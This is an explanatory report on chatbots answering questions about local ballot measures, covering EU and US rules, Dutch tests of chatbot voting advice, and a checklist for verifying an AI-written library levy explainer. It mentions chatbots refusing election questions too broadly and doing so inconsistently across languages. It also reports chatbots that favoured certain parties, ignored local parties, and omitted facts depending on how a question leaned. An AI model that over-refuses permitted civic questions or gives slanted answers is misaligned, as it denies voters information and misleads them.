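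General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* explains that a chatbot stays outside the high-risk category if it clearly refuses to give voting advice or provides only neutral facts about elections. Regulators could treat a chatbot without these safeguards like a voting advice tool. The paper's examples of neutral facts include voting procedures and objective information about parties and candidates, but not a summary of the arguments for and against a local tax.

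A company could respond by making its chatbot refuse more questions, which would hurt residents who have no local newspaper. Companies have done this before with election questions. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, compared how Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini blocked such questions in ten languages in 2024 and found major inconsistencies between languages.

The requirements aren't in force yet, because the EU has postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The Commission presented the guidelines as a draft in May, and even the final version won't be binding, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026). Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

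Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires search engines and platforms with more than 45 million EU users to assess and reduce risks to elections. But Stanusch and colleagues note that its moderation rules were meant for content that users post, and it is unclear how they apply to chatbot text. The duty also concerns overall risk, so it does little to help a town with a single wrong answer about its levy.

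Unlike most regulators, the Dutch data protection authority has tested chatbots itself. In October 2025, a week before a national election, it compared four chatbots with two established voting tools. The chatbots ranked either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%. Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025) puts the two parties' combined share in opinion polls at about 36%.

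The gap between 56% and 36% doesn't by itself prove bias, since the test users' opinions may not have matched the electorate's. The chatbots also almost never recommended some parties, such as the Christian Democrats, even to users whose views matched those parties exactly, which is stronger evidence of bias. In *AP warns* (2025), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warned voters not to use chatbots for voting advice and asked companies to prevent it. Most Dutch adults didn't plan to ask AI for such advice. In a survey that the University of Amsterdam (2025) reports, 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 were likely to do so, compared with 5.9% of those 55 and over.

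In March 2026, the authority warned that chatbots ignored local parties in the municipal elections, according to a headline on NL Times' *voting aid* page. *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a post by Beeble, which sells encrypted email, reports that fewer than 1% of the chatbots' recommendations named a local party. The figure needs a better source, but the pattern fits what happens when chatbots have little local material to draw on.

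The authority could only issue a warning. The minister told parliament that no Dutch body had the power to act against an AI voting tool that failed to give reliable information, and advised parties that found errors to contact its maker. The maker of keus.nl voluntarily took the site down after the bad press, but he had less reason to keep it running than OpenAI has to keep ChatGPT answering questions about elections. A library's supporters who found errors in an explainer would probably have to rely on a complaint button.

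The United States has no comparable federal rules for chatbots, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*. OpenAI supports a federal bill against deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates, but that bill wouldn't cover a local question such as a library levy. Bernard notes that it also wouldn't seem to place any burden on the companies whose models produce such content.

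Many states have laws against election deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos, usually of a candidate. These laws would rarely apply to an explainer, because a written answer that gives the wrong tax rate isn't a deepfake. Other state laws might apply, but any law that punished false statements about ballot measures would face a serious constitutional challenge. In 2014, a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law of this kind in a case brought by groups that opposed school levies.

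### Checking an explainer of the library levy

Since the law offers little help, whoever publishes an explainer has to do the checking. Suppose a small nonprofit wants to use AI to write a page about the library levy. It could take these steps:

1. Fix and date the sources. The nonprofit saves copies of the county's resolution, the old levy's resolution, the library's budget, the recording of the budget hearing, the committee's web pages and the taxpayers' group's leaflet. It notes the date of each and tells the model to use nothing else. Someone checks the figures in any scanned document by eye.
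2. State what a Yes vote and a No vote would each do. A person repeats every calculation. The new levy would raise $500,000 a year and the old one raises $360,000, so the library would get $140,000 more than it does now.
3. Attribute the arguments. "The library would close on evenings and weekends" becomes "The committee of library supporters says that the library would close on evenings and weekends".
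4. Say what is unknown. If none of the documents explains what the extra $140,000 is for, the page should say so.
5. Ask the question from both sides and compare the answers. The nonprofit asks what the levy would do, first neutrally, then as someone inclined to vote Yes and then as someone inclined to vote No. It repeats each version five times, because answers vary from run to run.
6. Have supporters and opponents read the draft. Each side can correct facts and the description of its own argument, but neither can veto the page.
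7. Log corrections. The page shows when it last changed, what was wrong before and how to report a mistake.

After the second and fourth steps, the core of the page might look like this:

> If Yes wins, the owner of a $300,000 home will pay $75 a year for six years, $21 a year more than now. If No wins, the current levy will expire this year and nothing will replace it. The same owner will pay $54 a year less than now, and the library will lose 60% of its budget. The county has not published a plan for the extra $140,000 a year that the new levy would raise, and the library has not said which services it would cut if the levy failed.

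Comparing the answers in the fifth step mostly means counting how many mention each fact. Suppose the $300,000 reserve appears in all five answers to the No-leaning question, one of the five neutral answers and none of the Yes-leaning ones. The model can evidently find the reserve but usually omits it unless the question leans No. The nonprofit must then decide whether a typical voter would want to know about the reserve, and in this case she clearly would.

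If all 15 answers omit the fact that tenants may end up paying part of the tax, comparing them won't reveal the omission. The people who read the draft might notice it, which is a good reason to include a tenant among them.

An opponent may be hard to find when nobody has organised against the levy. The nonprofit could ask someone who spoke against it at the budget hearing, or a resident who usually votes against new taxes. It shouldn't ask the model to act as the opponent, because the model would probably give only a generic argument about high taxes.

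Researchers have tested some of these steps, but usually in other settings:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Fix and date the sources | BallotBot improved answers on statewide measures; Dormuth and colleagues found that tools using party documents still made mistakes |
| State the effects of Yes and No | Ballotpedia does this routinely, but apparently nobody has tested it in AI explainers |
| Attribute the arguments | No direct test |
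| Say what is unknown | In a small pilot, one added sentence eliminated nearly all unsupported claims |
| Ask from both sides | Dormuth and colleagues found that wording can change answers, but not that comparing them leads to a better text |
| Have both sides read the draft | Long use in Wahl-O-Mat, where parties supply their own positions, but no test on AI explainers |
| Log corrections | No direct test |

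Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure. Researchers could give some residents the checked page and others a chatbot's default answer, then compare what each group knows about the levy and whether supporters and opponents both think the text is fair. The first two steps are probably the most valuable, because a wrong tax rate is easy to prevent and hard for readers to notice. The sixth step matters most for addressing slant, but it depends on people being willing to do it.

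### Who could pay for the checking

At the highest price per answer in the audit by de la Fuente and colleagues, the 15 AI answers would cost about $2.60. If the rest of the work took 15 hours at $40 an hour, the page would cost around $600, compared with $14,400 for a four-day panel of voters. The 15 hours is a guess, and a complicated zoning case could take much longer.

The county has the money and the documents, but it wants the levy to pass. A local library would normally be a good place for public information, but not for this vote. The county could pay a fixed fee for each measure's explainer while an outside body, such as the state election office, chose the writer. A writer then wouldn't lose future work by mentioning the reserve. The same arrangement would work for a county-wide tax or a town's charter change.

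Universities could do some of this work. In the Maryland project, a university lab gets help from state and county election boards, and students could check documents as part of a course. But Montgomery County has about a million residents and a large university next door, and most news deserts have neither. A community foundation could pay for a few pages a year, and the $100,000 that launched the news service in southern Illinois would pay for more than 160 pages at the price above.

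AI companies have the clearest practical interest in checked explanations of local measures, because their chatbots need reliable sources. They already use Democracy Works for information on voting procedure, and could support a similar collection of these explanations. They should have no say over the text, particularly when the measure concerns a data centre.

A checked page could reach many more residents than those who visit the nonprofit's website. If only three pages about the levy exist, a fourth that answers the obvious questions has a good chance of appearing in chatbots' answers. A correction could reach later readers the same way, but not people who had already asked and voted.
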